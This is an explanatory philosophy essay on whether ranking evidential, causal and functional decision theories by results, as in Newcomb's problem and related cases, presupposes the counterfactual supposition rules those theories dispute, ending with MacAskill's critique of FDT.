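# Whether "winning" presupposes the counterfactuals that rival decision theories dispute

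## Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. A decision theory, in the narrower sense, is a rule that takes an agent's options, beliefs and preferences and picks out the options she may rationally choose. Philosophers have long argued over two such rules, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a newer rule, functional decision theory (FDT), as a rival to both. The three agree about most everyday choices but disagree when, for example, somebody can predict what the agent will do.

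Some authors want to settle the dispute by results, counting a theory as better if its followers end up with more of what they want. Critics reply that judging which agent "would have done better" first requires a view of what depends on her choice, which is what the rival theories disagree about.

### Expected utility

In all three theories, the agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how good or bad the agent judges that outcome to be. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

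In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without studying at 5, passing after studying at 1, failing without studying at −2, and failing after studying at −8. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not.

- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
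- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study. If she had looked only at the four utilities, she might have concluded the opposite, since, whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. That reasoning leaves out the effect of studying on her chance of passing.

The sums use the probability that she passes *if* she studies. This could mean how confident she would be of passing after learning that she had studied, or how likely she would be to pass as a result of studying. In the exam case the two readings give the same numbers, because studying is a sign of passing only to the extent that it helps her pass.

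### The two boxes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the readings lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and gone away. Before leaving, it put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

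Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor that is 99% accurate, and Schwarz uses one that is 95% accurate. In the version used here, the predictor is 90% accurate both for agents who take one box and for those who take two, which keeps the arithmetic simple without changing the dispute. The agent in this version cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
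|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there. But 90% of people who take one box find the million, compared with 10% of those who take both.

### What changes when we suppose a choice

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would be the case if something were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." The "if" part is usually false but can be true, as when someone argues that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would have just the symptoms he has now. The counterfactuals that matter for decisions, such as "If she had taken one box, she would have left with nothing," concern choices, including those the agent does not make.

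To judge such a claim, we need a *supposition rule*, a rule for what changes and what stays fixed when we suppose that an agent chooses differently. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) show how much our conclusions depend on the rule, using an example adapted from Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we keep our knowledge that Kennedy was shot and infer that someone else did it. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we keep the course of events up to the shot, remove the shot, and conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

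*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with a numerical example. Alice thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a fire in her office building. If she supposes that the fire alarm is ringing, as if she had heard it, her probability of a fire rises to 3.2%. If she supposes instead that something from outside set the alarm off, whatever else was going on, her probability of a fire stays at 0.5%. Her probability that the building empties is 98% in both cases, since evacuation is an effect of the alarm.

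Eva and colleagues hold that evidential and causal theorists fundamentally disagree about which kind of supposition should be used to evaluate options. Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes the dispute similarly. On his account, an option's utility is the value you should expect on the supposition that you take it, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong to that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this picture for their own theory, FDT. They borrow it from the causal theorist James Joyce and say that FDT differs from CDT only in the constraints it places on what an agent imagines would happen if she acted otherwise.

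### Three formulas

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, gives the three theories a common form. In slightly simplified notation, its three equations are these:

| Theory | Expected utility of act *a* |
|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(*s* given *a*) × u(*a*, *s*) |
| CDT | Σ P(*s* given do(*a*)) × u(*a*, *s*) |
| FDT | Σ P(*s* given do(my algorithm outputs *a*)) × u(*a*, *s*) |

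Here *a* is an act, such as taking one box, and *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the opaque box being full. P is the agent's degree of confidence, u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome when the agent does *a* in state *s*, and Σ means that the products are added up over all the states. The rows differ only in the probability term.

In the first row, "given" has its ordinary meaning in probability theory. P(*s* given *a*) is the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. The agent treats her own act as evidence and asks what else it would lead her to believe. The division is undefined when the probability of *a* is zero, so an EDT agent cannot score an act that she is certain she will not perform.

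The do( ) in the second row comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. To compute do(*a*), we set the act to *a*, cut every arrow that leads into it, recompute whatever lies downstream, and leave everything else alone. Alice did the same when she supposed that something from outside had set off the alarm.

The third row also uses Pearl's operation, but the agent performs it in a different place. An FDT agent thinks of herself as running a decision algorithm, a procedure that leads from her beliefs and preferences to a choice, and she supposes that the algorithm has a different output. Under that supposition, her act changes, and so does anything else that computes or reliably predicts the same output. Pearl's method doesn't determine which place is right. *Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three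 in Newcomb's problem: the agent's act, the physical circuitry that produces it, and the output of her algorithm. The agent two-boxes if she operates on her act and one-boxes if she operates on either of the others.

FDT considers what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output on the same input. Mathematics determines that output, so a different one is impossible. A *logical counterfactual* is a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible, such as "If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, working calculators everywhere would show 3159 as the answer." (The sum is 7336.) No one has a satisfactory general account of what makes such sentences true or false, though this one sounds sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula takes as given a diagram of what depends on the algorithm's output, and they do not know how to derive that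 diagram from observation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT also needs a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

CDT has a milder version of this problem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what a deterministic agent "could have" done, given that she was always going to do one particular thing. David Lewis's answer, which Kment sets out, is to imagine a world that matches ours until about the time of the choice and then diverges through a small violation of the laws of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that both theories require the agent to imagine things that cannot happen. That is fair, but supposing that a law of nature is broken is different from supposing that a law of arithmetic is, and philosophers have worked out the first kind of supposition in far more detail.

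### The verdicts

For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

On the standard view, an agent who follows EDT takes one box, though some defenders of EDT dispute this. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice could give her about the prediction, in which case EDT also leads to two-boxing.

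A CDT agent holds that her choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so she assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full under do(one box) and do(both boxes).

- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is, so she takes both.

An FDT agent first supposes that her algorithm outputs "one box". Because the forecast depends on that output, the opaque box is 90% likely to be full under that supposition. If she instead supposes that the output is "both boxes", it is 10% likely to be full. Her expected payoffs are the same as the EDT agent's, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so she takes one box.

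But her reason is different, and it depends on how the predictor works. A predictor might go only by eye colour, because blue-eyed people nearly always take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes too, since her algorithm would have had no influence on the forecast.

Specific values of *p* make the size of the disagreement clearer. An agent who is nearly sure she will take both boxes should set *p* at about 0.1, and an agent who is nearly sure she will take only one box should set it at about 0.9.

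| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and FDT | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, agent expects to take both | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| CDT, agent expects to take one | $900,000 | $901,000 |

All three theories assign the two-boxer an expected payoff of $101,000 and the one-boxer $900,000. They differ on the expected payoff of the option the agent does not take. If the two-boxer had left the transparent box behind, her expected payoff would have been $900,000 under one supposition rule and $100,000 under the other.

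EDT and FDT agents act differently in other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the cancer doesn't depend on the act or on any algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the case is badly confused (if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish) and prefer one about blackmail. An honest predictor sends a letter about a rumoured $1,000,000 termite infestation only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, since paying proves that her house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents keep their money, since paying doesn't affect whether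 there are termites.

### Utility achieved

Yudkowsky and Soares want to rank the theories by "utility achieved", the utility we expect an agent to attain on average if she faces the same dilemma repeatedly. By that standard, they argue, the best agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem, and among the standard forms of the three theories, only FDT has followers who do both.

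Causal theorists often defend two-boxing by dominance, the principle that you should not choose an act when some alternative is sometimes better and never worse, other things held constant. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that whether an act is dominated depends on which other things are held constant. Two-boxing dominates if the forecast is held constant, but not if the forecast follows the algorithm's output. Each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so "dominance doesn't afford us a neutral criterion for deciding between candidate theories." They prefer instead to compare how much utility each theory tends to achieve in practice.

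They limit the test to what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the dilemma at hand. Otherwise, if a mind reader paid people for following EDT, those payments would count in EDT's favour. They have no formal definition of fairness, and they grant that they do not yet know formally what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

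The rival theories agree that, with a 90% accurate predictor, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. But claiming that a two-boxer did badly in terms of utility achieved requires another figure to compare with her $101,000. That figure could be the $900,000 averaged by one-boxers, who mostly faced full boxes, or the $100,000 she would have averaged by leaving the $1,000 behind with the contents of the boxes unchanged.

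## Where a counterfactual enters the claim that one agent does better

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI research organisation that Soares then directed, announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *New paper* (2017). MIRI claimed that FDT "outperforms all earlier theories in utility gained" in every case that Soares and Levinstein consider. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors frequently make such claims without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He finds this fault on both sides, citing, for example, Soares and Levinstein's assertion that EDT gets certain cases right and CDT gets them wrong, and James Joyce's remark that he is convinced CDT is right about Newcomb's problem.

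A *performance measure* is a stated way of scoring acts, agents, policies or theories by the utility obtained. Anyone who proposes one must choose what to score, which runs of the problem to count, when to take the score, and what to hold fixed in the comparison. Each choice can change who comes out ahead, even when everyone agrees on the payoffs.

### What to score, which runs to count, and when

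An act is a single choice on a single occasion. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a choice to each body of information the agent might have. The two can score very differently. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* begins from the standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. Suppose blackmailers know that a woman will expose anyone who threatens her, whatever the consequences for her. They mostly leave her alone, so her policy serves her well. But if someone threatens her anyway, exposing him may leave her worse off than paying him would, and then the act her policy requires scores badly.

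The formulas for expected utility don't score decision theories. As Sjölander points out, EDT's and CDT's formulas each assign a number to an act, without mentioning the theory that led the agent to choose it. To rank theories, we also have to decide which problems count. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which some other theory outperforms it. One possible response is that the two theories' followers don't face equivalent problems in such a case. Skalse notes that this response also affects familiar comparisons, including the one in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers and two-boxers usually face differently filled boxes.

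Which runs we count matters just as much. If we count every run of Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. If we count only the runs in which the opaque box was full, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. In the remaining runs, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Two-boxers therefore do better within each group but far worse overall, because most of the full boxes went to one-boxers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

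For the timing of the score, Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, supplies a useful game. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. Before the game the demon predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If it expects the same announcement either way, it learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows:

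| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is better whatever the demon guesses, so every theory recommends it. After tails, an EDT player announces Down. The demon foresaw this and guessed tails, so she gets 44. If she had been a player who announces Up after tails, the demon would have guessed at random and she would have averaged 34.

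Weatherson compares the EDT player with a follower of a causal theory by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. After tails, this player considers what each announcement would pay under each prediction the demon might have made. Up pays 34 if the demon predicted Up and 40 if it predicted Down, while Down pays 22 and 44. Up has the larger total, so the player announces Up after tails as well as after heads. The announcement therefore doesn't reveal how the coin landed, and the player can win the 400. This player averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. The EDT player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 overall.

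So the EDT player does better if we measure average returns after the coin has landed tails, and the follower of Gallow's theory does better if we measure them before the toss. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, the EDT player does better at both times. Yet that number is irrelevant to what to announce after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that average returns measure which theory a person would have been best off adopting at the start, and that defenders of EDT cannot coherently use them to decide what to do once the game has started. He exempts Soares and Levinstein because an FDT agent does let parts of the game that are already over affect her choice.

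### What to hold fixed

Suppose we have fixed the first three settings: we score the choice between one box and two, count every run, and take the score when the game ends. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, shows how a one-boxer and a two-boxer could still disagree about which of them did better. He imagines each of them making the same choice over and over. The opaque box is full 90% of the time in the one-boxer's long run and 10% of the time in the two-boxer's. We can then ask what each choice would earn in each long run.

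| | One-boxer's long run (90% full) | Two-boxer's long run (10% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The $901,000, for instance, is 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000. In Gallow's notation, each cell is the expected return of one act given that the agent has chosen some act, possibly a different one. The agent updates on her choice to get the probability that the box is full, then uses that probability to work out what the act in question would pay on average.

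Gallow's one-boxer, Erica, compares each act in its own long run, the top-left figure with the bottom-right one, and finds herself $799,000 ahead. The two-boxer, Chloe, says this is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe compares the two acts within each column, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better in both columns. They agree on how to calculate all four figures and disagree only about which to compare. Gallow later builds a new causal theory from Chloe's idea of equal opportunities. *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, a post about the foundations of decision theory, describes the dispute similarly. Causal theorists admit that the one-boxer ends up with the extra million but deny that the comparison is fair, since there was no million in the two-boxer's box.

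Erica compares the options as EDT requires, and Chloe compares them as CDT requires. An FDT agent agrees with Erica if the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm, and with Chloe if it depends only on eye colour, as in Soares and Levinstein's example.

Payoffs alone may not reveal which kind of predictor the players face. Suppose 1,000 blue-eyed and 1,000 brown-eyed people play. Of the blue-eyed players, 900 take both boxes and 100 take one. Of the brown-eyed players, 900 take one and 100 take both. The predictor fills the box for everyone with brown eyes and for nobody with blue eyes. Among the 1,000 one-boxers, 900 have brown eyes and find the million, so one-boxers average $900,000. Among the 1,000 two-boxers, 100 have brown eyes, so two-boxers average $101,000. A predictor that simulated each player's reasoning with 90% accuracy would produce the same averages.

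Suppose a player knows all this but doesn't know the colour of her own eyes. If she follows EDT, she takes one box, because doing so is evidence that her eyes are brown. If she follows FDT or CDT, she takes both, because neither her act nor her algorithm influences her eye colour. An FDT agent thus draws opposite conclusions from identical earnings, depending on what she believes would have changed with her choice.

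Sjölander proposes a single measure for all the theories. He imagines a policy-maker who could spread a decision theory through a population, by education or regulation, and asks how much utility people would get on average if everyone followed it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on Δ, which is how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Compared with EDT, following CDT gains each person the $1,000 in the transparent box and loses them an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one, so CDT wins if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor tracks people's algorithms with 90% accuracy, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and EDT wins by $799,000. If it bases its forecasts on eye colour, Δ is 0, and CDT wins by $1,000.

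This measure applies one standard to every theory and, unlike EDT's and CDT's formulas, scores the theories themselves, but the standard includes a supposition rule. To find out how people would fare under a different theory, Sjölander sets their theory from outside, as Pearl's method sets an act, and holds fixed whatever the theory does not cause. He proves that if agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure. An evidential theorist could reject the measure and compare people who already follow EDT with people who already follow CDT. If the one-boxers in the eye-colour population were the EDT followers and the two-boxers were the CDT followers, EDT would win that comparison by $799,000.

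### The charge of circularity

These examples suggest a general argument against judging the theories by results:

1. To rank choices by their results, we need to say what each choice would bring, including the choices that the agent does not make.
2. To say what a choice would bring, we need a supposition rule.
3. EDT, CDT and FDT have different supposition rules.
4. So a ranking of choices by their results inherits the dispute between the theories and cannot settle it.

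Terence Horgan found a circle of this kind in Newcomb's problem long before FDT. His *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) traced the disagreement to two ways of reading a conditional. On a *backtracking* reading, we let the past differ to fit the choice we are supposing. The one-boxer reasons this way, "If I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would get $1,000." On the other reading, we keep the past as it is. The two-boxer therefore reasons, "If I took both boxes, the opaque box would still hold whatever it holds now, and I would get $1,000 more than by taking one."

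Horgan favoured one-boxing, but in a 1985 paper, *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate*, he argued that neither side could justify its reading of the counterfactuals without relying on that reading. The one-boxer can say that people should act on backtracking conditionals because they would then almost certainly become millionaires. That "would" is itself backtracking, since it lets the contents of the box vary with the person's decision. The two-boxer can say that people should keep the past fixed because they would then always get $1,000 more than they otherwise would, but that "would" already keeps the past fixed. Each argument is sound by its own side's standards but gives the other side no reason to switch.

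Decision theory researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues in his post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed measure for comparing the theories' performance, because each defines an act's expected value differently. Someone who proposes to score acts by expected utility still has to choose a formula. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores higher under EDT's formula, and two-boxing scores higher under CDT's.

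### Counting the money

The natural reply is that we can count what people did earn, without saying what anyone *would* have earned. A thousand one-boxers leave with about $900 million in total, and a thousand two-boxers with about $101 million. No counterfactual goes into either total. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, as one of the arguments against CDT, that causal decision theorists tend to walk away with less money than evidential decision theorists.

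Weatherson quotes a careful version of the argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that the average returns to one-boxing exceed those to two-boxing, and that everyone can see this, so one-boxing foreseeably does better and CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option. The premise compares the earnings of two groups, but the conclusion is about the options open to one person. A causal theorist can accept the premise and still deny that any two-boxer passed up a better option. A two-boxer whose opaque box was empty, for example, got the most that anyone could have got from those boxes.

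Group averages often fail to show which option is better. People who spent last night in hospital are more likely to die this year than people who slept at home, but nobody infers that a sick person should stay at home. An evidential theorist can reasonably reply that a sick person knows her symptoms, and that among people with the same symptoms, those who go to hospital do better. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows nothing about herself that would remove the correlation between her choice and the million. If she did, for example because the prediction was based on eye colour and she knew hers, EDT would take that knowledge into account. So EDT does not recommend acting on every correlation in a population. But the relation that remains after accounting for what the agent knows is still a correlation, and the causal theorist objects that the million, like an undiagnosed illness, is already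 there or not, whatever the agent does next.

Better records wouldn't settle what players would have won by choosing differently. Suppose the organisers open every box afterwards and record each player's choice, the contents of her opaque box and her winnings. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Adding the $1,000 that each one-boxer left behind raises the one-boxers' average to $901,000. Both calculations use only what is in the records. But we can treat $901,000 as what the one-boxers would have earned by taking both boxes only if we suppose that the contents would have stayed the same, and $101,000 only if we suppose that the contents would have changed along with the choice.

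A randomized experiment, the usual way to find out whether a treatment works, would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decided which players took one box, and the predictor could not foresee the toss. The opaque box would then be full equally often for both groups, and two-boxers would earn $1,000 more on average. A causal theorist could call this a fair trial. An evidential theorist could reply that these players never faced Newcomb's problem, because the predictor predicted their choices no better than chance. If the predictor could foresee the toss, the one-boxers would again be far richer, and the causal theorist would object that the two groups had been given different boxes. The theorists disagree about what would make the trial fair for the same reason they disagree about the original problem.

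Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows with a proof he calls trivial that an agent who learns to do whatever has paid best before ends up choosing as EDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would see that one-boxing had gone with higher payouts and would take one box. Anyone who ranks choices by average earnings has therefore already adopted EDT's way of ranking them. This might count in favour of EDT, since its figures are easy to learn from experience, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept those figures as a neutral test.

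Premise 1 is therefore false if it concerns comparisons between groups of people, which require only addition, but true if it concerns comparisons between one person's options. We need the second kind of comparison to tell a two-boxer that she chose badly.

### Whether the theories' rules really conflict

Premise 2 can be defended against someone who accepts that comparing options involves counterfactuals but thinks a supposition rule is only a means of getting as much utility as possible. They might say that this goal is perfectly clear, so we could try out the various rules and keep the one that brings the most utility. But an agent who doesn't know what is in the box can only aim at *expected* utility, and the three formulas for that differ precisely in their probability term. Identifying the rule that brings the most utility also requires a supposition rule, because we have to compare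 what an agent gets by using one rule with what she would have got by using another.

Premise 2 does not establish that the choice of rule always matters. In the exam example, EDT and CDT assign the same values to studying and not studying, so by either standard a student who skipped her revision did worse than she could have done. Most ordinary talk about good and bad decisions concerns cases like this, which may be why "she would have done better" sounds like a plain report of fact.

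Premise 3 needs some care, because causal theorists don't all mean the same thing by a counterfactual. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* argues that the founders of CDT all rely on counterfactuals but disagree about how to interpret them and how much is settled about what would happen. David Lewis used counterfactuals in their standard English sense. Brian Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence, even if English conditionals don't always work that way.

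Skyrms's stipulation weakens one argument against two-boxing. *Two-boxing is irrational* examines two sentences that an agent could utter before choosing: that the forecast would have been one-boxing if she took one box, and that it would have been two-boxing if she took both. On the two-boxer's reading, whichever sentence describes the choice she does not make is false, even if the predictor is always right. The paper calls this dubious as a claim about English, since people often use such sentences in a backtracking way. That seems correct, but a causal theorist can follow Skyrms, give up the English sentence, and state her theory in terms of what a choice influences. We would still have to decide whether choices should be made in those terms.

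In some problems, two of the three rules agree. When the predictor models the agent's algorithm, EDT and FDT assign the same values to one-boxing and two-boxing, so their followers can agree that a two-boxer did badly. When a blackmailer sends a letter about termites, CDT and FDT agents can agree that paying wastes $1,000. The dispute affects a ranking only when the theories being compared assign different values to the same options. Soares and Levinstein's claim for FDT covers comparisons with both rivals across many problems, so the dispute affects at least some of those comparisons.

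### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The four steps establish that some standards based on outcomes cannot decide between the theories. Where the theories' rules give different values to the same options, ranking those options by the outcomes they would bring about doesn't show which rule is correct. To conclude that no outcome-based standard can decide between the theories, we would also need to show that every such standard ranks options in this way.

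Total earnings are one exception, since we can add them up without supposing anything counterfactual. But drawing advice from them requires a further principle connecting what a group earned with what one person should do, and causal theorists reject the principle that would favour one-boxing.

Another exception depends on timing. Suppose that before the predictor examines an agent, she can take either a pill that will make her take one box or a pill that will make her take both. If the forecast depends on which pill she took, her choice of pill causes the forecast. EDT, CDT and FDT then all assign a value of $900,000 to the one-boxing pill and $101,000 to the two-boxing pill. This valuation is a *neutral measure*, one compatible with the supposition rule of every theory being compared.

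A causal theorist can favor taking that pill and still hold that an agent who has taken no pill should take both boxes once the forecast has been made. In her view, the $900,000 is the value of an earlier act that influenced the forecast, and the later choice of boxes has no such influence. A defender of FDT thinks the same figure should guide both the choice of pill and the choice of boxes. They agree on how much each pill pays but disagree about whether that bears on what to do after the forecast.

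## MacAskill's objection that "gets the most utility" has no single meaning

A causal theorist who takes the one-boxing pill but defends two-boxing is judging the pill and the choice of boxes separately. The philosopher William MacAskill relies on the same separation in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong in September 2019. Much of the essay attacks FDT's advice, including its advice in one case to take a box that the agent knows contains a live bomb. MacAskill also examines what Yudkowsky and Soares treat as their most important argument, that FDT gets its followers more utility than its rivals do. He agrees with something like the spirit of this standard, but objects that they never specify what they are measuring and that FDT doesn't do better than its rivals on any precise version of the claim.

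### Six readings

MacAskill collects passages from the FDT paper and finds at least six different claims in them. Each leaves a question open.

| Reading of "FDT gets the most utility" | Open question |
|---|---|
| People who follow FDT get more utility | Over what period, and in which problems? |
| FDT gets more on average if an agent faces the same dilemma repeatedly | What may change between one repetition and the next? |
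| FDT gets more "in expectation" | Expected at what time, and by whose formula? |
| FDT tends to achieve more "in practice" | Which situations make up practice? |
| FDT does best in "fair" problems | Which problems are fair? |
| FDT does well across possible worlds, including ones the agent is not in | Which worlds count? |

The phrase "in expectation" comes from a discussion of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 in the other box behind. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. An FDT agent takes only one if the million is there. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an FDT agent can expect $900,100 before she looks (0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000, because she takes both boxes when the million is missing). A CDT agent can expect $101,000. But once an agent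 sees the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. MacAskill points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify when expected utility should be assessed or which notion of it they mean.

The reading about other worlds comes from a blackmail case. A blackmailer has a program that will publish something ruinous, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Someone who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 on 0.09% of occasions, or $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

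Refusing costs $100 less than paying when averaged over everyone who might receive such a letter, but $999,000 more for the woman who has received one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think she should choose the act that goes with the better imagined world, even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual ..." MacAskill doesn't find success in other worlds a compelling standard. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by it, depending on which worlds we may pick.

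MacAskill is also unimpressed by victories in a class of problems that nobody can define. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, suggested a more definite reading of "gets the most utility" as expected utility according to the prior, but MacAskill replied that the FDT paper contains no such criterion.

### Acts and procedures

MacAskill uses two distinctions from moral philosophy to explain why the ambiguity matters. One concerns what is being evaluated, which he calls the "evaluative focal point." This can be an act, a character, a motive, a disposition or a set of rules. Act utilitarianism judges acts by their consequences. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges sets of rules by their consequences, then judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules. Hooker can therefore call an act right even when a different act would have had better consequences.

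The other distinction is between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure*. The standard of success in chess is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thought about nothing else would play badly. She does better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that brings the most wellbeing, yet advise people to be kind to their friends and almost never lie. MacAskill notes that someone who learns that utilitarianism is true might do less good as a result, for example because others come to think that she uses people as means to an end.

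MacAskill interprets Yudkowsky and Soares as most often asking which decision theory, used as a procedure, would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime. Philosophers usually propose CDT and EDT as criteria for rational acts, so MacAskill concludes that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT." As a criterion, CDT implies that taking both boxes is rational because it has the best expected effects, but not that people should go through life calculating expected effects. A causal theorist can therefore agree that people who run FDT grow richer, and even try to become one of them, without giving up CDT.

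This goes too far if FDT is also a theory of which acts are rational, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a "normative principle for action." Rule-consequentialism judges acts by way of rules and act utilitarianism does not, but they are still rivals because they disagree about which acts are right. FDT and CDT are rivals in the same sense when they disagree about how many boxes to take.

The distinction still exposes a gap in the argument. Even if people who run FDT get the most utility, we need a further principle to conclude that the acts FDT selects are rational, such as "An act is rational if the most rewarding procedure would select it." Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were not the one that produces the best outcomes. MacAskill's examples are meant to make this seem less strange, but the chess example does so less well. A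 good chess rule is good because it tends to lead to moves that help a player win, whereas the most rewarding procedure in Newcomb's problem leads every time to an act that is irrational according to CDT. The closer comparison is with someone whose honesty does a great deal of good over her life but leads her to refuse to tell a lie that would have done more good on one occasion. A utilitarian can praise her character and still criticise that refusal.

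### Each theory's own expected utility

MacAskill also argues that even if someone could define the class of fair problems, saying that FDT appears superior in the classic cases would be "simply begging the question." Causal theorists hold that two-boxing has more expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The rival theories disagree about what expected utility is, so the act each theory recommends has the most expected utility by that theory's own account.

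The smoking lesion problem makes this easy to see when we set it beside Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Smokers then escape cancer 10.8% of the time and non-smokers 89.2% of the time, so EDT assigns $109,000 to smoking and $892,000 to not smoking. By CDT's and FDT's rules, the chance of cancer is the same either way, and smoking is simply worth $1,000 more. The following table shows which act each theory ranks higher, and by how much:

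| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box, by $799,000 | Not smoking, by $783,000 |
| CDT | Both boxes, by $1,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |
| FDT | One box, by $799,000 | Smoking, by $1,000 |

If we score FDT, EDT and CDT by the figures in any one theory's row, only that theory gets both problems right.

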